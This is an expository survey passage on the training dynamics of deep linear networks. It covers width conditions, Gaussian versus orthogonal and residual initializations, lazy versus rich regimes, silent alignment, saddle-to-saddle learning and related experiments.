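The two-weight failure is the smallest case of a result in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (Bartlett, Helmbold and Long, 2018). The paper studies networks with square layers that all start as the identity matrix. These are a simplified version of residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If Φ is symmetric, the layers stay symmetric and equal to one another, and they keep the eigenvectors of Φ. So the problem splits into separate scalar networks, one for each eigenvalue of Φ.

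If all the eigenvalues of the target Φ are positive, training succeeds. Under gradient flow, each eigenvalue of W starts at 1 and moves steadily toward its target λ, so it never drops below the smaller of 1 and λ. The corresponding eigenvalue of K is therefore at least N·min(1, λ)^(2−2/N). For gradient descent, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the depth and with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, if the network is deep enough for that ratio. The theorem applies even when the target is far from the identity, where training starts. For example, it covers Φ = diag(3, 0.1), although the identity is 2.2 away from Φ and has no deficiency margin.

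If a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue, training fails. For example, the target −I in two dimensions is a half turn of the plane, which a deep network could represent as many small rotations, each close to the identity. Gradient descent from the identity never reaches this solution, because its layers stay symmetric and so can't rotate anything. Bartlett and colleagues show that stopping early or penalizing the layers' distance from the identity doesn't help. They prove convergence for asymmetric targets that turn every vector by less than 90 degrees, but only with a modified algorithm that corrects W after each step and rebalances the layers.

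Targets close to the identity are easier to handle, whatever their symmetry. Bartlett and colleagues' method works when the distance between Φ and I is at most 1/(10e), or about 0.037. Arora and colleagues raise the limit to 0.5. At any smaller distance, σ_min(Φ) is above 0.5, so the identity has a positive margin.

### Wide layers with random weights

In practice people initialize the layers at random, without balancing them or knowing the target. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, by Du and Hu, gives a width that guarantees convergence from such starts. The theorem makes no assumption about the inputs or targets.

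Let r be the rank of X, and let κ be the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by its smallest nonzero one. Let W* be a best-fitting linear map, with largest singular value ‖W*‖. With standard normal initial weights and the scaling factor 1/√(mᴺ⁻¹d_y), the theorem requires, for some constant C,

m ≥ C·N·max{rκ³d_y(1 + ‖W*‖²), rκ³ log(r/δ), log N}

and η ≤ d_y/(3N‖X‖²), where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X. With probability at least 1 − δ, each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ηNσ_min(X)²/(4d_y), where σ_min(X) is the smallest nonzero singular value of X.

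K then starts close to its average value, and Du and Hu prove that throughout training its eigenvalues stay between

0.3·Nσ_min(X)²/d_y and 3·Nσ_max(X)²/d_y.

To get there, they control the layer products in the formula for K. At the start, each product stretches the relevant vectors by between 0.8 and 1.2 times its typical factor. They then prove three statements together, by induction over the steps:

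- the loss has shrunk geometrically so far;
- no layer has moved far from its initial value;
- every layer product still stretches vectors by between 0.75 and 1.25 times its typical factor.

If the loss shrinks geometrically, so do the gradients, and the total change to each layer stays bounded however long training lasts. This bound doesn't depend on the width m, whereas the largest singular value of a random m × m layer is about 2√m. In a wide network, each layer therefore changes little relative to its initial weights, and the layer products hardly change. This keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix K above its lower bound, so the loss shrinks again at the next step.

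With the largest learning rate allowed, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 1/(12κ). Gradient descent on a one-layer network also needs a number of steps proportional to κ, so depth increases the number of steps by at most a constant factor. For κ = 10, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 830 steps, regardless of depth.

The required width is very large, however. For ten layers, ten outputs, inputs of rank 10, κ = 10 and ‖W*‖ = 1, the formula gives a width of two million times the unspecified constant C.

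### One number per layer

Du and Hu set their result against Shamir's theorem about the narrowest possible networks, in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*. With one example and input 1, the Gram matrix is also a number,

K = Σ_i (∏_{j≠i} w_j)²,

so each layer's contribution is the squared product of all the other weights.

In the first of Shamir's two settings, the weights are random with mean zero and variance one. A standard normal number, for example, has an average absolute value of just under 0.8, so the average absolute value of a product of 50 of them is below 0.00002. Every term of K is then tiny, and so is the gradient. Shamir proved that, with probability exponentially close to one, the gradient stays tiny everywhere within a certain distance of the start. The number of steps the weights need to leave this region therefore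 grows exponentially with depth, even if the learning rate is itself exponentially large.

In the second setting, all the weights start close to 1 and the target is −1, so their product has to pass through zero. The weights shrink together, and the product gets close to zero long before any weight changes sign. With seven weights, K is about 7 at the start, but once they have all reached 0.5, it is 7 × 0.5¹², or about 0.0017. Eventually one weight crosses zero, after which the others grow and the network converges. Shamir proved that the middle phase, when K is small, lasts exponentially long in the depth.

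Under mild conditions on the initialization, gradient descent eventually converges, and Shamir gave an upper bound on the number of steps that is also exponential in depth, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At a fixed depth, this bound is proportional to the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

Shamir also trained networks with 25 × 25 layers, and in some of them the training time seemed to grow exponentially too, depending on how random the initialization was.

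### Why products of Gaussian matrices lose their size

A Gaussian matrix of width m, divided by √m, preserves a vector's squared length on average. In any one draw, the squared length is multiplied by a random factor that has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, divided by m. Over many layers these factors multiply, and rare large products keep the average at 1 while the typical product falls. For example, a factor that is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 has an average of 1, but a typical run of ten such factors has five of each, and their product is about 0.24.

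Different directions also shrink at different speeds. When ten perpendicular vectors pass through the network, each layer stretches the first by a factor with m degrees of freedom. The part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first has one dimension fewer to land in, so its factor has m − 1 degrees of freedom and is slightly smaller on average. The tenth vector's factor has m − 9. These differences accumulate over the layers and spread the singular values of the product apart. In a long product of 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller typically doubles with every layer.

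For 100 layers, the typical values (geometric means) are:

| Width | Length of the first vector | Tenth direction relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

The kth direction shrinks relative to the first by a factor of about e^(−(k−1)N/(2m)). A network with d_y outputs needs d_y such directions to keep their size, which requires a width well above N·d_y. The width in Du and Hu's theorem contains the same product.

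Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, used this shrinkage to prove a lower bound on training time. If no layer of a depth-N network is wider than about N^(1−γ), with 0 < γ < 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for a number of steps exponential in N^γ. An untrained network with outputs near zero has a loss of about 0.5‖Y‖². Shamir's first setting is the special case of width one.

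The proof shows that any product of at least a tenth of the layers is exponentially small. K is then exponentially small too, because its term for layer i contains the product of all the layers before i and the product of all the layers after i. One of these products covers roughly half the network or more, so it is exponentially small, and the other can be at most polynomially large. Du and Hu had left open whether the width needs to grow with depth, and this result shows that for Gaussian weights it must grow almost in proportion to depth.

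### Orthogonal layers

Random orthogonal layers, scaled to the size of Gaussian ones, avoid both problems. Saxe and colleagues had already noticed that K then starts out in good shape at any depth, and Hu and colleagues proved that it stays that way. The required width is

m ≥ C·r̃κ²(d_y(1 + ‖W*‖²) + log(r/δ)), and also m ≥ d_x,

where r̃, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values of X divided by the largest of them, and is never more than r. The depth doesn't appear. In the numerical example above, with δ = 0.1, the formula gives at most 25,000 times C instead of two million times C, and it gives the same number for a thousand layers.

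The proof follows the same induction as Du and Hu's, with tighter bounds. Every layer product stays within 10 percent of its initial scale, and the eigenvalues of K stay between 0.6·Nσ_min(X)²/d_y and 2·Nσ_max(X)²/d_y. The required width doesn't depend on depth because each layer has to move only a distance of order 1/N to fit the data, so the combined effect of all N layers on the product doesn't grow with N. With Gaussian layers, the intermediate products can be larger by a factor of √N, so the same movements can change the product more.

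The constant C still matters, since some width is necessary. If each layer has a single weight, an orthogonal start sets every weight to 1 or −1. If the product of the weights has the wrong sign, they all shrink toward zero at the same speed, and with small steps the network never converges. In experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the width needed for training stayed constant as depth increased for orthogonal starts, but grew in proportion to depth for Gaussian ones.

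### A start that works for every target

Gradient descent on balanced layers can stall when W has to pass close to a matrix without full rank. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, avoid this by unbalancing one pair of layers. They initialize the last layer to zero and all the others to the identity. The network then computes the zero map at initialization, which would be a saddle point if the layers were balanced.

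The conserved difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ starts at zero for every pair of layers except the last, where it is −I. Hence

W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ = I + W_NᵀW_N

at all times. Since the earlier layers are balanced with one another, the product A = W_{N−1} ··· W_1 satisfies

AAᵀ = (I + W_NᵀW_N)^(N−1).

Every eigenvalue of the right-hand side is at least 1, so on whitened data the last layer's term in K is at least the identity. The other terms can only add to it. The smallest eigenvalue of K therefore never drops below 1, and the loss obeys L(t) ≤ e^(−2t)L(0) for any square target and any depth.

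Suppose a network with two scalar weights starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and is trained toward a target of −1. The weights end at 1.272 and −0.786, and K = w₁² + w₂² rises from 1 to 2.24, so it stays away from zero. Training from the balanced start (1, 1) fails to reach the same target.

With finite steps the conserved quantities drift slightly. Wu and colleagues control the drift with a small learning rate, of order 1/N³, and gradient descent then needs at most on the order of N³ log(1/ε) steps. In their experiments the number of steps grew more slowly, roughly as √N for the target −I and as N for random targets. The hidden layers need only be as wide as the input.

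Shamir's exponential lower bound is consistent with this because it concerns initializations that draw every weight in the same way, whereas here the last layer is deliberately initialized differently from the others. This initialization also requires no knowledge of the target, unlike a deficiency margin.

### Recent results for finite width

In Du and Hu's proof, K stays close to its initial value if the network is wide enough. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In 2025, two groups proved convergence outside this regime, each under its own restrictions.

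*A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) covers two-layer networks of finite width, trained with finite steps on any smooth, strongly convex loss. On whitened data with squared loss, the smallest eigenvalue of K is σ_min(W_1)² + σ_min(W_2)², so it is enough to keep one layer from losing rank. Random weights do this through their imbalance, D = W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ, which stays nearly constant during training. Because W_1W_1ᵀ is positive semidefinite, W_2ᵀW_2 is at least D in every direction. Likewise, W_1W_1ᵀ is at least −D.

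If the hidden layer has at least d_x + d_y units and the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, D has d_y positive and d_x negative eigenvalues with probability one. The smallest positive eigenvalue is a lower bound on σ_min(W_2)², and the absolute value of the negative eigenvalue closest to zero is a lower bound on σ_min(W_1)². With one input and one output, two hidden units are enough. For example, let W_1 be the column (1, 0) and W_2 the row (0, 1). Their product is zero, but D = diag(−1, 1), so under gradient flow the squared length of each layer stays at least 1 and K never falls below 2.

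Xu and colleagues prove linear convergence for a schedule of learning rates that start small and may grow during training. Near the solution, the guaranteed rate is that of the one-layer model, worsened by the ratio between their upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of K and their lower bound on the smallest. This ratio approaches 1 as the width grows, for suitable initial scales. Earlier proofs gave a rate worsened by the square of the ratio. However, the mild width condition guarantees only that the lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue is positive, and this bound can be very low if the initial weights are small.

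*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) also gives an explicit rate for shallow linear networks. Training first leaves the region around the start and then converges linearly. The rate in both phases depends on the imbalance when training switches from the first to the second, and a smaller imbalance makes training slower.

Greater depth is harder. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, prove convergence in polynomial time for four layers with small Gaussian weights. They describe it as the first global guarantee for deep linear networks from random starts beyond the regime of Du and Hu. Its scope is narrow:

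- all the layers are square;
- all the singular values of Φ are equal;
- the loss includes a strong penalty on imbalance, which ordinary training doesn't have;
- for real weights the guarantee holds with a probability of only about one half, although for complex weights it can be as high as one likes.

The second condition excludes tasks with both strong and weak modes, which networks learn in stages. The last arises because balanced gradient flow can't change the sign of the determinant of W, and a random real initialization has the wrong sign half the time. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss then fails to reach zero if the layers are exactly balanced. With complex weights, the determinant can go around zero instead of through it, so the sign is no obstacle.

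In the favorable cases, the weights first align and then grow past the saddle at the origin, after which the loss converges as it would near any good solution. The second step is the hard one because K starts out almost zero. Luo and colleagues track a matrix built from W and use its smallest singular value as a lower bound on the singular values of the layers. In the idealized version of the argument, this value never decreases while the weights escape the saddle.

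According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), there is still no general theory of convergence from arbitrary initializations for nonlinear networks of finite width.

### Why width matters for random starts but not for balanced ones

Balanced networks of width 25 and width 2,500 follow the same path if they start from the same W. This is consistent with Du and Hu's proof that width matters for convergence, because they do not hold the initial W fixed across widths.

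The end-to-end equation takes the initial W as given. If the layers are balanced, W and the data determine K, and width has no further influence as long as no layer is too narrow to represent the target. A random start fixes only the distribution of the individual weights, so the width determines how large the layer products are, and therefore how large K is. For example, if a network has a hundred layers with one weight each, and the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, their product is typically about 10⁻²⁸ and training is stuck. If all the weights are 0.99 instead, the layers are balanced, the product is 0.37 and K is about 14. For a target of 1, this network trains quickly at a suitable learning rate, although it has the same width.

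In a wider network, W also need not determine K. The network with two hidden units has W = 0 and K = 2, whereas a balanced network that computes the same zero map has K = 0. Similarly, the last layer of a wide random network uses only d_y of the m directions in the preceding hidden layer, and at initialization these are nearly orthogonal to the directions that carry the inputs. Both layers can therefore be large while their product is small, which is impossible for balanced layers. As a result, an error in a direction that W doesn't yet represent can shrink from the first step, without the corresponding singular value having to grow first.

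## When the Gram matrix stays fixed and when it changes

How much K changes during training depends mainly on its initial size. In the lazy regime, K starts large, and the network can fit the data with tiny weight changes that barely affect K. In the rich regime, K starts near zero. The weights have to grow a lot before the network can fit anything, and K grows with them.

### One network in both regimes

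A network with one input, one output and m hidden units can train in either regime. Let the vector p hold the weights of the first layer and the vector a those of the second. With input 1 and target 1, the output is f = a·p, the residual is R = f − 1, and K = ‖a‖² + ‖p‖². Under gradient flow, da/dt = −Rp and dp/dt = −Ra, so

df/dt = −RK and dK/dt = −4Rf.

These two equations imply that K² − 4f² never changes. If the output starts at zero and K starts at K₀, then K = √(K₀² + 4f²) throughout training, and it ends at √(K₀² + 4).

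Suppose the network has 10,000 hidden units, the initial weights have variance m^(−γ), and a and p start perpendicular. Then K₀ = 2m^(1−γ), and the exponent γ decides the regime:

| γ | K at the start | K at the end | Change in the weights, relative to their initial length | Half-learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200.01 | 0.5% | 0.0035 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 47% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 930% | 2.6 |

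In the first row, K is effectively constant and the error decays as e^(−200t). In the last row, K grows by a factor of 100 and learning begins with a plateau.

### Why wide networks barely move

The first row is the standard scaling for two layers, in which a random network's outputs are typically about as large as its inputs. The output is a sum of m terms, one for each hidden unit. At the start these terms have random signs and largely cancel. The corrections from training all push the output the same way, so they add up, and each hidden unit has to supply only 1/m of the total correction. A typical weight starts at about 0.1 and moves by about 0.0005, a relative change of 0.5 percent. At width 100 the relative change is 5 percent, and in general it is about 1/(2√m). The relative change in K is smaller still, about 1/(2m).

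Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved the general version in 2018, in the paper that introduced the NTK. Under the standard scaling, K stays at its initial value throughout training for networks of any depth, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes the boundary between the regimes in terms of distances in weight space. If γ is below 1, random initial weights lie close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. For two layers with γ = 0.5, the distance to the nearest global minimum shrinks as m^(−1/4), and the distance to the nearest saddle grows as m^(1/4). If γ is above 1, the weights start close to a saddle, and the distance to a global minimum doesn't shrink with width.

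In the lazy regime the residual follows the linear equation d vec(R)/dt = −K(0) vec(R). For a wide random linear network, K(0) is close to a multiple of XᵀX ⊗ I, so the end-to-end matrix takes the same path as in one-layer regression, but faster. The network therefore loses the bias toward low rank that depth can produce. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20 percent of its entries. In the lazy regime the solutions had almost full rank, and their error on the missing entries was no lower than if every entry had been predicted as zero. With small enough initial weights, this error approached zero.

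### Lazy training without a wide network

Width is only one way to make K large. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a criterion for any differentiable model. It compares J, the matrix of first derivatives that gives K = JJᵀ, with H, the array of second derivatives. Training is lazy if

‖R‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² is much smaller than 1 at the start.

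The second derivatives measure how fast J changes as the weights move, and the larger ‖J‖² is, the less the weights need to move. In the example, ‖H‖ = 1 and ‖J‖² = K₀, so the ratio ‖H‖/‖J‖² is 1/K₀, which is 0.005, 0.5 and 50 in the three rows of the table.

Multiplying the model's output by a large constant α also makes the ratio small, provided the output starts at zero. For a single hidden unit with initial weights 0 and 1, K grows by a factor of 2.24 during training, but by a factor of only 1.0002 if the output is 100 × w₂w₁. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of those of the linearized model, in which J is constant. They doubt that lazy training explains the success of practical networks, because the image classifiers they tested were much less accurate when trained this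 way.

Imbalance between the layers is another route. In the example with one input and one output, the conserved quantity K² − 4f² equals

(‖a‖² − ‖p‖²)² + 4(‖a‖²‖p‖² − (a·p)²).

The first term measures imbalance and can be large at any width. The second measures how far a and p are from being collinear, and it can be nonzero only with at least two hidden units. Wide random networks are lazy mostly because of the second term.

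Dominé and colleagues give exact solutions for two layers with imbalance δI, which cover the range between the regimes. For a mode with target strength 1 that starts at zero, the eigenvalue of K grows by a factor of 20 when δ = 0.1, 2.2 when δ = 1 and 1.02 when δ = 10. They also show that a common random initialization approaches this form of imbalance as the network becomes wide.

A network's hidden units can change even when K stays almost constant. Suppose w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, with target 1. K moves only from 100 to 100.02, but w₁ goes from 0 to 0.1, so a hidden unit that didn't respond to the input now does. If we swap the starting values, the hidden unit's response hardly changes. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) make a related point about networks with nonlinear units in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. As width grows, each unit in the last hidden layer moves less and less,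 but the combined length of their movements doesn't vanish. In the linear example, too, that length is about 0.5 times a typical hidden activity at any large width.

### Silent alignment

In the rich regime, K changes in both direction and size, and these changes can happen at different times. Atanasov and colleagues call it silent alignment when the eigenvectors of K turn toward the task before the loss visibly changes.

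Suppose a two-layer linear network has whitened inputs and one output, and its best-fitting map is s times a unit vector β. Let a be the second layer's weights and p = W_1β the hidden activity produced by the input β. While the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero and the residual is almost constant, so da/dt ≈ sp and dp/dt ≈ sa. The sum a + p grows as e^(st) and the difference a − p decays as e^(−st). The two vectors therefore become nearly equal, whatever their initial values. The hidden activity produced by other input directions barely changes in this phase.

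K has eigenvalue ‖a‖² + ‖p‖² in the task direction. In any other input direction it has ‖a‖² plus a small constant, so the ratio between the two approaches 2. In a network with N layers it approaches N. Suppose s = 1, and a, p and the hidden activities for the other directions all start perpendicular to one another with length 0.001:

| Time | Eigenvalue of K in the task direction | Ratio to the other eigenvalues | Output relative to target |
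|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000002 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0000075 | 1.58 | 0.000004 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 1.99 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 2.00 | 0.011 |
| 7.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.97 |

By t = 3 the ratio is within 1 percent of its final value, but the loss has fallen by only 0.04 percent. After that, K grows by a factor of about 5,000 while its eigenvectors stay the same.

Alignment takes a time of order 1/s, however small the initial weights are. Learning starts at about ln(s/ε²)/(2s), where ε is the initial length of a and p, so smaller initial weights separate the two phases further. Atanasov and colleagues give a time twice as long, but their formula for the growth of the weights implies this one. With three or more layers, the two times vary as the same power of the initial scale, so shrinking the weights no longer increases the ratio between them. In simulations of a three-layer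 network, alignment still came first.

### When the final function is a kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input x as k(x)·K⁻¹y, where k(x) holds the kernel's values between x and each training input, K is the Gram matrix, and y holds the training targets. A lazy network that starts with zero output makes this prediction after training, with K at its initial value. Atanasov and colleagues asked when a trained rich network's predictions follow the same formula with the final K.

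In silent alignment, the outputs start near zero, and K(t) = g(t)K_∞ by the time the loss begins to fall, where g(t) is a scalar and K_∞ is the final matrix. Because g changes only the speed of training, this is sufficient for the network to follow the same path as a model with the constant kernel K_∞ and end at the same solution. The approximation error is of order εᴺ, where ε is now the scale of the initial weights in an N-layer network. With several outputs, even the weakest mode has to align before the network learns the strongest one. This is hard to achieve with two layers if the mode strengths are 100 and 1.

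The condition generally fails when the inputs are correlated. Early in training, the first layer grows toward XXᵀβ instead of β. If XXᵀ = diag(4, 1) and β points along (1, 1), the first layer initially grows along (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away. It then has to turn toward β while the loss is falling, so K changes by more than a scale factor.

Even so, in a linear network with one output, kernel regression with the final K gives the right function. Atanasov and colleagues call this a peculiarity of linear networks. The final K favors the direction β by some factor, but β already points along the smallest weight vector that fits the data, so favoring it more strongly doesn't change the answer. Agreement with the final kernel is therefore weak evidence for silent alignment in these networks, and testing K during training is more informative.

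### Two timescales in high dimensions

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out both phases for tasks with many modes. Their October 2026 paper assumes that:

- the inputs are whitened and training follows gradient flow;
- the second layer starts at zero;
- the first layer starts as √(2ρ) times a random matrix with perpendicular unit rows, so ρ sets the scale of the initialization;
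- the hidden layer is narrower than the input.

For their high-dimensional results, the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units grow in proportion, and so does the number of modes in the task. The imbalance is then a multiple of the identity, and the solution by Riccati equation applies. At a fixed time, as ρ goes to zero, the end-to-end matrix W divided by ρ approaches

2 sinh(tΦ) Π cosh(t(ΦᵀΦ)^(1/2)),

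where Π is the projection onto the random subspace of inputs that the first layer initially responds to, and sinh acts on the singular values of Φ. The matrix W is still of size ρ, but a mode of strength s grows roughly as ρe^(2st). Strong modes pull ahead of weak ones, and the singular vectors of W turn toward those of Φ in a time of order one. The squared error in the k strongest directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t), up to a constant. With strengths 3 and 1, the bound for the strongest direction falls by a factor of 55 per unit of time.

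A mode becomes visible in the loss when ρe^(2st) reaches order one, which happens at

t ≈ ln(1/ρ)/(2s).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a mode of strength 3 activates at t ≈ 3.1 and one of strength 1 at t ≈ 9.2. The loss falls in separate steps when the task has few modes, but with very many modes the steps merge into a threshold that moves smoothly down the spectrum. At t = 5, the network has learned the modes stronger than about 1.84 and almost nothing of the weaker ones. In the limit of small ρ, the remaining error comes entirely from modes below the threshold, not from misaligned directions.

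The width of the hidden layer affects how fast the alignment happens. If the layer is wide enough for every mode in the task, the subspace of inputs that the network uses aligns exponentially fast. If it is narrower, training has to separate the modes just above the cutoff from those just below it. Their strengths are nearly equal, so this takes a long time, and the squared error falls only as 1/t.

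Because the learning time depends on the logarithm of ρ, the separation needs a very small initialization. At ρ = 0.01, the mode of strength 3 activates at time 0.77, before the directions have much time to settle. Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ in the simulations that compare the moving threshold with theory. They expect early alignment to occur even without whitened inputs, because input correlations enter the equations only through terms that are negligible while the weights are tiny. However, the argument of Atanasov and colleagues implies that without whitening the directions would generally have to turn again later.

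### From saddle to saddle

The loss falls in separate steps because the weights pause near a series of saddles, the first at the origin and the next where W has rank one. Li and colleagues described this process as greedy low-rank learning. Jacot and colleagues, who call it saddle-to-saddle dynamics, trained a four-layer network of width 100 to recover a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, and its training loss showed three plateaus.

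They proved the first step. As the scale of the random Gaussian initial weights goes to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path that a network with one hidden unit per layer could follow, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. The theorem covers general convex losses and doesn't need balanced weights, but it requires the gradient at the origin to have a single largest singular value. It holds with probability one for networks with two or three layers. For deeper networks, they could guarantee a probability of only one half, because they couldn't rule out that the weights get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

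The escape time depends on depth in the same way as for aligned starts. For initial weights of scale α, the escape time is of order ln(1/α) with two layers and α^(−(N−2)) with N ≥ 3 layers.

The rest of the sequence is a conjecture for general networks, and there are two obstacles to a proof. First, the path could approach the second saddle from a direction that prevents it from escaping. Second, in deeper networks, all second derivatives vanish at the origin but not at the rank-one saddle, so the argument for the first escape doesn't carry over. For two layers under the assumptions of Martin and colleagues, the closed-form solution avoids both problems. It shows that W passes through the best approximations to Φ of increasing rank until it reaches Φ or its rank reaches the number of hidden units.

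*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) extends this analysis to a wider class of two-layer networks. The method divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. During a plateau, each dormant unit turns toward the direction that best matches the current residual. A small unit can turn quickly while adding almost nothing to the output, so the loss stays flat. When one unit grows large enough, it joins the active set, and the active units together lower the loss until they settle. The method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. The paper proves that it matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in which each input passes through its own two weights, but there is still no general proof.

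### What one step changes

Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated how far a single step of gradient descent turns the features. They considered infinitely wide linear networks with one output, scaled at the border between the regimes. One step changes the feature kernel of layer ℓ from K_x = XᵀX/d_x to

K_x + (η²d_ℓ/n²) K_x y yᵀ K_x, with d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ··· + ℓ²,

where η is a learning rate that already includes the scaling with width. The new term has rank one and points toward the targets. Its size grows quickly with depth, since d_ℓ is 1 in the first layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth.

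They tested whether this helps prediction by using the kernels for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The updated kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, and the constant is exactly 1 without a penalty. Scaling up the predictions partly undoes the penalty's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no step size beats well-tuned ridge regression on the initial features. The step can help if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends on that direction. They prove an advantage for signal-to-noise ratios between about 0.13 and 0.48 when there is one example for every five input dimensions and the variance is 11 along that direction and 1 elsewhere. So early alignment doesn't by itself improve prediction, at least after one step.

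### Accuracy that falls before it rises

In classification, early alignment can show in the accuracy even when the loss is flat, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, not on the size of the scores. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found in *The Accuracy Well* that the accuracy of networks with small initial weights often rises quickly, then drops, and recovers only much later, when the loss falls.

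In a two-layer network trained on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, accuracy can fall and then recover because the modes grow at different rates. At first the Gram matrix K hasn't changed, and the outputs move in proportion to K(0) times the targets. If the network is wide enough to average out the randomness in its initial weights, its outputs are a scaled-down copy of the best linear fit and give the same classifications. But while the weights stay small, a mode of strength s grows on average as sinh(2st). For strengths 3 and 1, the ratio between the modes is close to the correct value of 3 at t = 0.1, about 56 at t = 1 and about 3,000 at t = 2. The network then classifies by the strongest mode alone. Accuracy falls if the weaker modes are needed to tell the classes apart, and recovers once they grow. The theorem takes the initial weights to zero first and the width to infinity second,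 and it assumes a gap between the strongest modes and the rest.

In the most extreme case, the network must learn a random assignment of p inputs to p possible outputs. In the limit of large p, accuracy rises to 100 percent during training, falls to zero and later returns to 100 percent, provided the width is more than about 0.63p. Accuracy falls because outputs shared by many inputs have stronger modes, so random errors in their scores grow faster than the correct scores of rarer outputs and eventually exceed them. If every input has its own output, all modes are equally strong, and accuracy in a two-layer network never falls.

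One-layer networks largely avoid this drop, because their accuracy can't fall by more than the error rate of the final least-squares classifier. In experiments on MNIST, accuracy dropped in linear networks with two and three layers but not in a one-layer network, although all three can represent the same maps.

For three or more layers, Gusev and colleagues proved the rise and the fall by combining their argument with Jacot and colleagues' analysis of the first saddle escape. Beyond three layers, the guarantee therefore again holds with a probability of only one half. They proved the recovery only for aligned starts. Their theorem also doesn't account for the drop that deeper networks showed in experiments even when all the modes were equally strong.

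## Experiments that test the formulas on linear networks

The formulas for K and the learning curves assume infinitely small steps, and most also assume whitened inputs and balanced or aligned layers. Real training runs satisfy these conditions only roughly. Experiments on linear networks can show how much this matters. The network is the same as in the theory, so any gap between a run and a formula must come from one of the assumptions. These experiments can't show whether the formulas hold for nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues value solvable models mainly as a source of phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

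### Seven modes from small random weights

In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with the simulated training of a two-layer network. The task had 32 items with orthogonal inputs and 1,000 features, whose values passed down a five-level binary tree and flipped with probability 0.1 at each branch. The learning rate was 0.0005, and the modes started at a strength of about 10⁻⁶. The initial weights were random, so they did not line up with the modes as the formula requires.

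If each feature is +1 or −1, the expected mode strengths are about 81 for what all the items share, and 56, 47, 38, 29 and 19 for the splits from the root of the tree down to the leaves. The formula then predicts that the strongest mode will be half learned after about 225 steps and the weakest after about 880. Saxe and colleagues plotted seven of the 32 modes, and the simulated curves stayed close to the formula. The simulated modes rose somewhat later than predicted because unaligned modes compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues measured this delay over 100 random starts.

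The run tested little besides the alignment assumption, because the inputs were already whitened and the steps were small. At the end of training, the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of K was only about 0.08.

### Up to a hundred layers

A second experiment tested the prediction that the number of training steps levels off as a network gets deeper. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer to classify the MNIST digits, at fifteen depths from 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices). At each depth they tried twenty learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that learned fastest. They measured learning time as the number of steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold, close to the lowest error a linear network can reach. Because the networks were linear, the researchers could send the matrix YXᵀ through the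 layers instead of 50,000 images, which made the deepest runs practical.

The networks started aligned, with every mode at a strength of 0.001. As predicted, learning times levelled off with depth and the best learning rate fell in proportion to 1/N. But the plateau can be high. For a single mode with s = 1, suppose the learning rate is always 0.1 divided by the final eigenvalue of K. The mode equation then gives these half-learning times:

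| Weight matrices | Steps to half strength |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69 |
| 9 | 2,800 |
| 19 | 5,400 |
| 99 | 8,900 |
| Infinitely many | 10,000 |

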